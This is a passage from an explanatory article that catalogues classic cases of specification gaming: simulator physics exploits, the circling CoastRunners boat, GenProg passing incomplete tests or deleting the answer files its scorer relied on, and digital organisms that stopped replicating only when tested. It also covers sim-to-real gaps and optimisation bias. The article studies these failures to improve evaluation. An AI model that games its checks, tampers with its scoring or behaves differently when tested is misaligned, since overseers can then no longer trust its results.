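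Agents also exploited the physics engine. The paper mentions this only in general terms, but OpenAI published a blog post with examples. Dharna and colleagues describe one in which hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, and it went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Packt Hub, a technology news site, describes another, in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards. The first example is easier to judge, because a solid ramp would not pass through a solid wall, so the seekers would still have a ramp. The launch is harder to assess without knowing the forces involved, since a body can gain some height from a real ramp.

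Some hiders won in a way that did not depend on faulty physics. In early versions the play area had no boundary, and hiders could pick up a box or a piece of wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. A real hider on an endless plain could do the same, so the behaviour passes the replay test and the flaw is in the game's rules. The researchers fixed it by adding walls and a penalty. In the published version, an agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10 points.

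A fault in the physics can also go unexploited for a long time. With 64,000 pieces of experience per training update, the agents took about 132 million games to learn to lock away the ramps, and with 16,000 or fewer they never reached that stage. When Baker and colleagues made the play area less varied by removing its walls, training produced at most four of the six stages. Box surfing therefore never appeared, although nothing suggests they changed the rule that made it possible. A simulator that causes no trouble in small or simple training runs may still contain a flaw that a larger run will exploit.

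## Which classical cases exploited the measurement of success?

### Proxies that rewarded the wrong thing

Some of Sims's creatures scored highly by exploiting his fitness measure rather than an error in his simulator. In his land environment, which had gravity and friction, a creature's fitness was its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs that pushed or bodies that moved like snakes, but according to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to keep moving forwards.

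A tall body starts with potential energy because the simulation places it upright. If a rigid tower h metres tall tips over about its foot, its centre moves h/2 metres horizontally. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of h/20 metres per second, so a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. The short trial also raised the score, since a tower can fall only once and its average speed would drop in a longer run. More accurate physics would not have solved the problem, because a real tower also falls. Sims instead let each creature settle before scoring began, so that a tower had already fallen by the time its speed counted.

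Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, bred creatures to jump. He first measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall, motionless tower whose centre of gravity was already high. Krcah then measured the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold, and only watching them revealed why. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air.

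The revised measure followed a single block, whereas jumping requires the whole body to leave the ground. Let z_b(t) be the height of block b at time t, and let b₀ be the block that started lowest. Krcah's revised measure is on the left, and one closer to his aim is on the right:

$$
\max_t \, z_{b_0}(t) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \max_t \, \min_b \, z_b(t)
$$

The two measures agree for a creature that jumps and stays upright. For the somersaulter, the measure on the right stays low because the head is near the ground while the foot is in the air. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether Krcah tried a measure like this. Nobody built the somersaulter, and the height its foot would reach in reality depends on how hard a real joint could kick. But ordinary mechanics allows a heavy falling head to lift a light foot, and it allows a tower to stand still.

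Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only a finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking it. In the published version, the brick counts as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, assuming that only a brick in the gripper can be that high. While they were designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face, which rises when the brick is upside down.

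The two accounts differ slightly. Krakovna and colleagues say the stacking task was measured by the height of the bottom face. They say a fuller measure would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues mention only a mistake in the grasping reward, which makes it sound more like a coding slip. In both accounts, the program measured the chosen point correctly, and a physical arm could also flip a brick.

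Popov and colleagues do not describe how they repaired the measure, but they found a way to use fewer proxies. When they started each attempt at a random point along a successful one, they needed to reward only the finished stack.

### Games that paid repeatedly for the same thing

For a video game, the true environment is the software that people play, so no physical replay is necessary. The water in a boat-racing game doesn't have to behave like real water, because nobody wants the policy to steer a real boat. The simulated and true dynamics are the same, so the dynamics gap is zero and any difference between score and real worth belongs to the measurement gap.

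OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, timing its turns to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

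Krakovna and colleagues call the points for targets a shaping reward, which is a reward that designers give on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. They note that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". This means that the reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

$$
F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)
$$

where Φ is a number that says how promising a state is, and γ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the rewards around any loop add up to zero. A boat that earned points for getting closer to the finish, and lost them for moving away, would therefore gain nothing from a lap of the lagoon. In CoastRunners, every lap paid for three more targets.

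OpenAI suggested remedies but did not report trying any of them on this game. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish, or people could judge its runs. OpenAI thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. Dharna and colleagues point out that the layout also mattered, since the agent probably would not have learned to circle on a course without the lagoon. But the lagoon is part of the game that people play, so its role does not make this a physics exploit.

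StarCraft II agents exploited a similar loop. In a benchmark by Mikayel Samvelyan and others, a separate agent controls each unit in an army, and the agents earned reward for damage, measured as the hit points or shield points the enemy lost. Units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill these units, let their shields recover and then damaged them again. For example, if a unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, killing it at once earns 150, but each full recovery of the shield lets the agents earn another 50.

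The researchers patched this exploit, although Dharna and colleagues do not explain how. Deducting points whenever a shield regrew would work, because each cycle would then add up to zero. Correcting the simulator's dynamics would not fix the exploit, since shields also regenerate when people play. Similarly, many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed in the early levels of the dungeon and kept killing monsters, without pursuing the amulet that a player must retrieve to win.

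### A judge who could not see depth

The robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object had no hand-written score to exploit, because a person's comparisons of short clips took its place. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a neural network called a reward predictor finds a reward r̂ that explains the person's choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

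$$
\hat{P}[1 \succ 2] = \frac{\exp \sum_{\text{clip 1}} \hat{r}}{\exp \sum_{\text{clip 1}} \hat{r} + \exp \sum_{\text{clip 2}} \hat{r}}
$$

where each sum adds up the predicted reward over a clip. The agent trains on r̂. A hand in front of the object looked like a hand holding it, so it would have won against clips of a hand that was nowhere near. The predictor then had to give hovering a high reward to explain those choices. Comparing it with a real grasp would not have corrected the mistake if the two looked the same.

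The method allows for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, but a misleading camera angle pushes the answers in the same direction every time. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. It gives no figures for how often the hand had hovered or how well the lines worked.

A learned reward can be wrong even when the judge makes no mistakes. In an experiment with the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that compared clips using the game's true score. They collected all the comparisons at the start of training, before the agent had reached most of the situations it would later encounter. The reward predictor trained on these comparisons captured only part of the true reward, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.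 This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same events. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

### Scoring code and stored results

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. A programmer supplies the program and a set of tests, and GenProg randomly changes the code, favouring versions that pass more tests. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013), Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, compares automated repair to a child who gets into the bath as told and then objects that nobody mentioned washing.

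MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order, but not whether it contained the same numbers as the input. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Weimer reports that more tests led to a better repair.

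He had seen a similar result with a small web server that had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to the server. None of the five tests of normal behaviour used POST, so GenProg closed the hole by removing the feature. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

In another project, researchers limited the processor time a candidate program could use, to stop programs from running forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping programs perform no computation, so they stayed within the limit, but a limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

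In a case involving the programming language PHP, the scoring code was at fault. On Unix systems, a finished program reports its outcome as a number whose bits record different things, such as whether it crashed. PHP's test software and GenProg's wrapper around it unpacked the bits differently, so a version that always crashed registered as having passed.

GenProg also deleted the correct outputs that one scoring program relied on. The researchers kept these outputs in text files, and candidates scored well if their own output was close to them. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still plainly broken. Lehman and colleagues explain that one candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and that the scoring program awarded a perfect score when the files were missing, so other candidates received perfect scores without doing anything unusual.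 In the terms of Leike and colleagues, deleting the files is tampering, while returning an empty list is gaming. The same process of random changes and selection produced both, so tampering did not require a program to understand how it was scored.

Researchers eventually got proper repairs in these cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours. A better model of physics would not have helped, because a program's true environment is the computer people use it on. The equivalent of a replay is to run the repaired program on its users' actual work. Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass the tests.

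GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, write in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025) that someone can always construct a program that satisfies the tests but not the full, unwritten requirements. They also argue that deleting a feature is sometimes acceptable. In one experiment, they replayed 12,000 past PHP requests to a web server after GenProg had closed a vulnerability, in some cases by disabling the replacement of single characters in text. The share of requests with a changed response was not statistically different from zero. If an attack is under way and nobody is available to write a better repair, the server's owner may want a rarely used feature removed. Removing POST is therefore an exploit only if the server's users need POST.

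### Behaviour that changed under test

A measure can also mislead because test conditions differ from those the designer cares about. Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations and tried to keep replication rates from rising. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

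Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. This let them pass the test, because the system removed only mutants that replicated faster than their parents.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Replication rates still rose, because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. In a simplified model, an organism performs a task with probability p on any occasion. It passes the test with probability 1 − p and benefits from the task on a later occasion with probability p, so the chance of both is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Chance behaviour could therefore get a mutant through a brief test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along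 each line of descent and removing any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

An experiment by Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune had a simpler flaw of this kind. They wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. Their program always alternated food and poison, so networks with almost no connections scored highly by eating every other object, whatever it was. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order.

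The simulated dynamics were not at fault in either experiment, so correcting them would not have removed the exploit. The organisms did stop replicating during the test, and the networks did eat the food and leave the poison.

### Accurate scores and false ones

Most of the scores in these cases were accurate. The towers moved at the speed Sims's program recorded, the boat hit its targets, and the sleeping programs used almost no processor time. Measuring the same quantities again would only have confirmed the scores. Someone had to notice that the quantities were poor stand-ins for the goals, usually by looking at the behaviour.

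The hovering hand, the crash that counted as a pass and the missing target files all produced false readings. The hand was not holding the object, the crashed program had not passed, and the broken programs did not produce the correct output. An independent check of the same fact, such as a second camera, separate code to read the crash report, or a protected copy of the files, would have exposed each of these. Ofria's organisms needed to be measured in their normal environment, because a second instrument in the test environment would have given the same reading as the first.

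Whether a reading is false depends on what it is supposed to report. The flipped brick's bottom face was high, but the arm had not grasped the brick. Likewise, the empty list was in order, but the program had not sorted anything. If we take each measure literally, as the code defines it, both readings were accurate measurements of a poorly chosen quantity. The fix is then to change the definition, because the instrument already works.

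It is hard to be confident that a definition of success has been fixed. Krcah and Ofria each made a sensible correction, and in both cases evolution then produced a new exploit. An engineer who fixes a collision routine can check it against a real collision, but no similar check shows that a definition of jumping is complete.

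## Which cases are mixed or hard to place?

In Sims's program, one part moved the creatures and another scored them, so a fault could be in one part and not the other. Some simulators also compute the measurements that make up the score, so a single wrong number can be both a physics error and a measurement error.

### Simulators that take the measurements

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land. The aircraft hooks on to a cable, and a computer slows it by braking two drums of tape attached to the cable. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the setup. Each candidate program set a new brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable, and a simulator calculated the aircraft's position, speed and deceleration and the forces on it. The score depended on where the aircraft stopped in each simulated landing,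 its greatest deceleration, and the greatest forces in the cable and on the hook. Programs collected penalties for exceeding limits, such as 335 metres of tape or 2.8 g for the pilot, and a perfect program would have collected none.

Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected to wait many generations for a good program, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so the simulator seemed the likely cause. Some programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero. A force of zero put no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so these programs earned a perfect score. By comparison, the best of the 80 programs in Feldt's 1998 paper failed 392 of 10,000 test landings.

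Lehman and colleagues do not say whether the false zero affected the simulated motion, the score or both, but the published scoring rules suggest an answer. If the simulator had also used the zero to move the aircraft, the aircraft would have kept rolling. A program that let it pass the 335-metre mark received 80% of the maximum penalty for overrunning, and more if the aircraft was still moving there. The heaviest landings Feldt allowed for involve 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy, so stopping within 335 metres requires an average force of at least

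$$
\frac{88.1 \times 10^6 \text{ J}}{335 \text{ m}} \approx 263{,}000 \text{ N}
$$

If a simulator shows such an aircraft at rest before the mark with a peak force of zero, it must be using one number for the motion and another for the score. Most likely, then, a huge force stopped the aircraft but was not counted in the score. However, the 1997 version may have scored landings differently. If it did not penalise overruns, an aircraft that never slowed down could also have scored well.

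On the likelier explanation, the simulated motion was right and the reward channel was wrong, as with the hovering hand. But the brake would fail a replay on a real runway, where a force gauge would register the strain if the hook survived. A score that collapses on replay normally indicates a physics exploit. Here it would collapse because the faulty force reading was part of the simulator, so the replay would replace it too. If an evaluator corrected only the motion and kept the faulty reading, the brake would keep its score. It therefore meets the definition of a measurement exploit, although it could not have worked outside the simulator.

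Feldt warned that a program used to evaluate every candidate is a "single point of failure". In his later paper, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), none of 400 evolved programs exceeded the cable's limit, and he suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might do. If the force calculation had still produced false zeros, the same reasoning could have led someone to buy a cable that snapped.

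William Punch and a group of physicists searched for new forms of carbon. They wanted low-energy arrangements of atoms similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms, and used the physicists' model of the forces between atoms to calculate fitness. Evolution found very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point.

Lehman and colleagues do not give the physicists' formula, but a standard one called the Buckingham potential shows how this can happen. It gives the energy of two atoms a distance r apart as

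$$
V(r) = A e^{-Br} - \frac{C}{r^6}
$$

where A, B and C are positive constants. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. With suitable constants, the formula is realistic at ordinary distances. As r approaches zero, however, the repulsion never exceeds A while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. A simulation that starts with the atoms apart seldom gets there, because repulsion keeps them away from each other. An evolutionary algorithm can put them anywhere.

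The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught the case. Both complaints were fair, because the energy model served as both the physics and the score. The physicists patched the model, but evolution found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

The two-part formula requires a score that stays the same while the dynamics change. Correcting the energy model changes both, so the formula cannot divide the error between them. Still, real atoms repel each other strongly at close range, so a correct model would give this arrangement a very high energy and a very poor score. In that respect, the case resembles a physics exploit.

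Lehman and colleagues classify the carbon atoms as a case of misspecified fitness functions and the aircraft brake as a bug. But in both cases, a program miscalculated a physical quantity at an extreme value and the score relied on it, so classifying them differently is hard to justify. They explain the carbon case by saying that fitness functions often leave out what experts take for granted.

That explanation fits two other cases they discuss better. An evolved lens system performed twice as well as designs that earlier work had identified as probably the best, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. When Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, the high-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of rock that an expert dismissed at once. Neither result requires an error in the physics, since light may well pass through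 a 20-metre lens as calculated, and very different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes.

### Bugs in the real environment

A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*, and the agent exploited two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The agent got points for killing the enemy and the game did not count its own death, so it could repeat this until the run reached its limit of 100,000 frames. The second bug was new even to the game's original developers, although they had worked on a different version. After the agent completed the first level in a particular way, the game did not move on to the next level, and the platforms blinked while the agent kept gaining points. This raised the best reported score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's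 counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

"Correct dynamics" could mean the behavior the programmers intended or the behavior of the game that people play. The game presumably departs from the first but matches the second. As with the boat race, the second meaning is the relevant one, so the million points are a measurement exploit if the researchers wanted an agent that could clear levels. If they only wanted a high score, the agent did what they wanted. Researchers usually run Atari games on an emulator, a program that imitates the original console, so the newer bug might be in the emulator and disappear on a real console. Lehman and colleagues attribute the bug to the game but do not mention a test on the original hardware.

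The five-in-a-row program that crashed its opponents is a clearer case, because the crashes happened in the competition itself. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entry used an evolved neural network that could output a very wide range of coordinates. Evolution favoured networks that immediately made moves extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the new move, ran out of memory and forfeited.

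The opponents' way of storing the board made this possible. If a program stores every square in a rectangle, a move a million squares away both horizontally and vertically requires it to store a trillion squares, while a program that lists only the occupied squares would need one more entry. The score correctly recorded wins, and a distant move is arguably legal on an infinite board, but the wins did not measure skill at getting five in a row.

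The StarCraft II units that left their field of control also won real victories. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that this happened in experiments without reward shaping, so the agents were not collecting points for damage along the way. The team saw the rewards rising and assumed that the agents were learning to fight, until they watched the battles and realised that the game's built-in player was doing the fighting. The score correctly recorded who had won, but it didn't show that the built-in player was giving the orders.

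Whether this exploit still works when replayed depends on which program counts as the true environment. In the benchmark, it worked every time the built-in player took over and won. But the researchers' software imposed the boundary, not StarCraft II itself. If they had wanted a policy for ordinary matches, their software would have been a kind of simulator. A policy that had learned only to walk out of bounds would presumably lose a match if the built-in player didn't take over.

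### Real physics that nobody expected

Adrian Thompson evolved circuits to distinguish a high-frequency electrical signal from a lower-frequency one, using a real chip whose connections software can rearrange. After 5,000 generations, a circuit did this perfectly, so Lehman and colleagues place it among the legitimate results. However, the circuit worked only at the temperatures in Thompson's laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. When he disabled parts of the chip that weren't connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, which suggested that those parts had a subtle electromagnetic influence on it.

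Thompson used no simulator, so his circuit can't be a physics exploit as defined here. It has the same practical weakness, though, because its score depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. The two-part formula can describe this if we replace the simulated dynamics with those of the chip on his bench, and the true dynamics with those of another chip in a warmer room. The first bracket then measures how much of its score the circuit loses in the move. Whether the circuit is an exploit depends on what Thompson wanted, since it worked as a single device but failed as a design for other people to copy.

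Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's circuit failed at its task even on the bench. According to Dharna and colleagues, Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, which usually set the timing, to see whether evolution would find another way. Their fitness function rewarded any measurable signal, then the right frequency, then steadiness. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers.

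The fitness function sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, which is long enough to estimate the frequency but not to show that it will last. A longer sample would have revealed the fluctuations, but it might not have revealed that the signal came from outside the circuit, because a nearby computer could have broadcast a steadier one. The researchers would have had to shield the circuit or switch off the computers to find that out.

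The radio is best classed as a measurement exploit, since the physics was real and the error was in how the output was scored. Like Thompson's circuit, it also depended on its surroundings. More accurate simulated physics would not prevent such a case and could make it possible. A simple circuit simulator does not model radio waves, so evolution inside it could not have produced a receiver.

Other surprising results contradict an experimenter's assumption without exploiting the score. In work by Ecarlat and colleagues, an algorithm searched for ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting that the arm could only push the box. The algorithm found movements that struck the box so that it forced the fingers open, and the fingers then held it firmly. Lehman and colleagues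 classify this as unintended debugging, but the box really did reach the new places. The researchers had wrongly assumed that a gripper without a working motor cannot grip. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether this follow-up used a simulated or a real arm. If it was simulated, the same movements could still fail on a real arm, because its gripper might be too stiff or might break.

In an older case, the simulator had a bug that made the task harder, and the networks did not exploit it. In 1996 David Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target in mid-air, and found that this suddenly took five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The successful networks turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole arm. They repeated this until the arm reached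 the target.

The replay test could easily mislead here. While the main motor wasn't working, a network's commands to it had no effect, so selection didn't favor sensible ones. On a real arm with a working motor, those commands might swing the arm away from the target. The score would then drop sharply even though the network had gained nothing from the bug.

### Sorting cases by their repair

The hiders who ran away forever with a piece of wall are hard to place. Dharna and colleagues admit that the case could easily have gone with the exploited rewards, but they place it with the exploited environments because the researchers fixed it by changing both the reward and the environment. That reason supports either category equally well, so the repair doesn't settle where the case belongs.

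The boundary is partly fuzzy, because an exploit usually needs several conditions at once, and removing any of them will stop it. Bird and Layzell could have sampled for longer, which changes the score, or turned off the computers, which changes the environment. But engineers choose among such repairs for cost and convenience, so their choice is a less consistent way to classify cases than the replay test, which applies the same criterion to each one.

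Some cases, such as the boat race, have no reported repair to go by. Other repairs don't work, as Punch's physicists found.

Classification by repair also doesn't settle whether the behaviour was an exploit at all. Both collections describe simulated robots that learned to move without using their feet. In the earlier collection, an algorithm searched for the fastest gait of a six-legged robot for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers thought the robot couldn't walk with no foot ever touching the ground, but one flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution. In the later collection, Batra and colleagues removed the rule that ended a trial when a humanoid fell, to see which gaits would appear. The humanoid fell over and pushed itself along with its hips. Dharna and colleagues list this under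 exploited environments and call the two robots' behaviour similar exploits. Both robots met the criteria of the search, and the only error was the researchers' belief that this was impossible.

### The classical cases compared

The table below applies the replay test to each case, keeping the original measure where possible. "Observed" means the behaviour scored well in the environment that counts, such as the published game or the laboratory bench. "Firm" means the answer follows from basic mechanics or the task itself, and "inferred" means it depends on details nobody has tested.

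| Case | What it exploited | Would the score survive true dynamics? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding humanoid | Overlapping legs in Box2D | No | Firm |
| Twitching swimmers | Integration errors in fast motion | Mostly not | Inferred |
| Jumpers that struck themselves | Faulty collision code | No | Firm |
| Vibrating soft robots | Coarse time steps | Mostly not | Inferred |
| Robots that walked up walls | Unexplained game-engine bug | Probably not | Inferred, cause unknown |
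| Box surfing | Pushing force without contact with the ground | Not for legs or wheels | Inferred, depends on the machine |
| Ramp pushed through a wall | Faulty contact physics | No | Firm |
| Hiders that ran away | Play area without a boundary | Yes | Firm |
| Falling towers | Average speed over a short trial | Yes | Firm |
| Somersaulting "jumpers" | Height of a single block | Probably, perhaps with a lower score | Inferred |
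| Flipped Lego brick | Wrong reference point on the brick | Yes | Firm |
| Hovering hand | View from one camera | Yes | Firm |
| Circling boat | Points for targets | Yes | Observed |
| StarCraft shield damage | Reward for repeated damage | Yes | Observed |
| NetHack monster-killing | Game score | Yes | Observed |
| GenProg's false repairs | Incomplete tests and faulty scoring code | Yes, on the same tests | Observed |
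| Organisms that stopped replicating | Difference between test and normal conditions | Yes | Observed |
| Networks that ate every other object | Fixed order of food and poison | Yes | Observed |
| Aircraft brake | Overflow in the force calculation | Not with a real force gauge | Inferred |
| Carbon atoms at one point | Energy model at zero distance | No | Firm |
| *Q\*bert* points | Two bugs in the game | Yes | Firm for the known bug, inferred for the other |
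| Distant moves in five-in-a-row | Opponents' use of memory | Yes | Observed |
| StarCraft units out of bounds | Handover to the built-in player | Yes, within the benchmark | Observed |
| Thompson's circuit | One chip and the laboratory's temperature | Only in those conditions | Observed |
| Radio "oscillator" | Short sample and nearby computers | Yes, on the same bench | Observed |
| Gripper forced open | No flaw in the score, only a mistaken assumption | Probably | Inferred |

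## What happens to a physics exploit outside the simulator?

A policy moved from a simulator to a real machine still sends the same kinds of commands to the motors. If it was exploiting faulty physics, it keeps behaving the same way, but its score collapses. A real copy of one of Sims's twitching swimmers would keep jerking its small parts back and forth, but without the free energy that drove it through the simulated water.

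A design that relies on a physics exploit usually fails in its first real trial, because most such exploits supply nearly the whole score in every simulated run. Twitching made the swimmers fast, so their evolution did not also favour a proper stroke. An exploit that matters only in rare conditions can stay hidden for longer. If it causes a failure in one real run in 100, an engineer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. Feldt's aircraft brake might have passed tests with light aircraft if its force calculation overflowed only for heavy ones.

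A policy that exploits a flawed simulator may damage the robot that runs it, as Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) warn in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. Simulated gears don't wear out and simulated falls break nothing, so training doesn't discourage wear or falls unless the score penalizes them. In the brake example, the first heavy landing could have snapped the cable.

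### The reality gap on hardware

Roboticists also call the sim-to-real gap the reality gap. In *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) attribute it mainly to motors, sensors, timing and the physics of contact between robots and objects. They put a real robot arm and several simulated copies through the same movements, 20 times each, and tracked the real arm with cameras accurate to a millimetre. They concluded that simulators can accurately reproduce the arm's own motion but not its interactions with objects, such as pushing a cube along a table. One physics engine became unstable even when a single joint moved, apparently because the simulated arm was colliding with itself. The researchers left most settings at their defaults, so an expert might have got better results. Still, Sims's jumpers and Cheney's vibrating robots also exploited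 errors in simulated contact.

Muratore and colleagues trained policies for two balancing machines, one that tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained in a single simulator, using the manufacturer's values for masses and friction, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, each policy had 40 attempts with the ball and 10 with the pole, but the policies succeeded in only 2 trials with the ball and none with the pole.

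Exploitation would produce these failures, but a large drop on replay doesn't prove that exploitation caused them. The robots that slid along simulated walls are better evidence, because the researchers knew which collision setting the agents were exploiting. Wong and colleagues cite another hardware result in which a small omission from the simulator had a large effect. In an assembly task, real robots succeeded 50% of the time when the simulator modelled irregular action timing, and never when it did not.

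None of the classical physics exploits seems to have reached hardware. Researchers saw a body vibrating across the floor or flying into the air and fixed the simulator before trying the behavior on a robot. The exploits that do reach a real robot are therefore likely to be less obvious, so it is hard to tell whether a failed policy was exploiting a simulator error or was merely fragile.

### Why optimisation finds simulator errors

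Choosing the highest-scoring of many policies tends to select one that the simulator overrates, even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose an engineer has 100 policies that would perform equally well in reality, and the simulator's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy picked at random gets a fair score on average, but the engineer picks the one with the highest score, which is the one with the most positive error.

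Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single error is below x, and φ(x) the corresponding density, the familiar bell curve. The largest of 100 errors is below x only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰⁰. Its expected value is therefore

$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{largest of 100 errors}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 100\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{99}\,dx \approx 2.51
$$

The winning policy's score is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations, and the entire excess disappears on replay. The overestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 policies and about 3.9 with 10,000.

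Selection still does some good when the policies really differ. If their true quality is also normally distributed, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average that comes from error is

$$
\frac{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{quality}}^2}
$$

where each σ is a standard deviation. If both are 1, the winner of 100 leads the average by about 3.5, half of it real and half of it error. If the errors vary three times as much as the quality, 90% of the lead is error.

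Simulator bugs are usually worse than this because the errors they cause don't follow a bell curve. Nearly all policies may get an accurate score while a very few get one that is far too high. If one random policy in 10,000 triggers a collision bug, the simulator will look excellent in most tests, but a random search through 10,000 policies has a 63% chance of finding the bug. Training may find it sooner because it builds on small gains.

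Muratore and colleagues call the resulting overestimate the "simulation optimisation bias". They let ξ stand for the physical parameters of a simulator, such as masses, friction and delays, and treat the true values as an unknown draw from some distribution. J(θ, ξ) is the score that policy θ can expect in simulator ξ, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average score over n simulators drawn from the distribution. The bias is

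$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] \;\geq\; 0
$$

The first term is the winning policy's expected score in the sampled simulators, and the second is the highest true average score any policy could achieve. The bias can't be negative because the winner scores at least as high in each sample as the truly best policy, whose sample score equals its true score on average.

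One example of this bias is a person who will be shot straight up by a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person wants to fly as low as possible but can adjust only how far the spring stretches. When the person chooses the best setting for 30 randomly drawn simulated planets, the average flight looks about 0.9 metres lower than the best actually achievable. The bias shrinks as the number of simulators grows. The calculation covers only errors in the parameters, so it doesn't account for a bug in the collision code, which is the same in every sampled simulator.

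### Fireballs that never formed

Some researchers replace the hand-written simulator with a learned world model, a neural network trained to predict how an environment will respond to actions. The model's errors are harder to find because there is no collision routine to inspect. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside such a model of a scene from the video game Doom, where the agent must dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved if the average over 100 runs exceeds 750.

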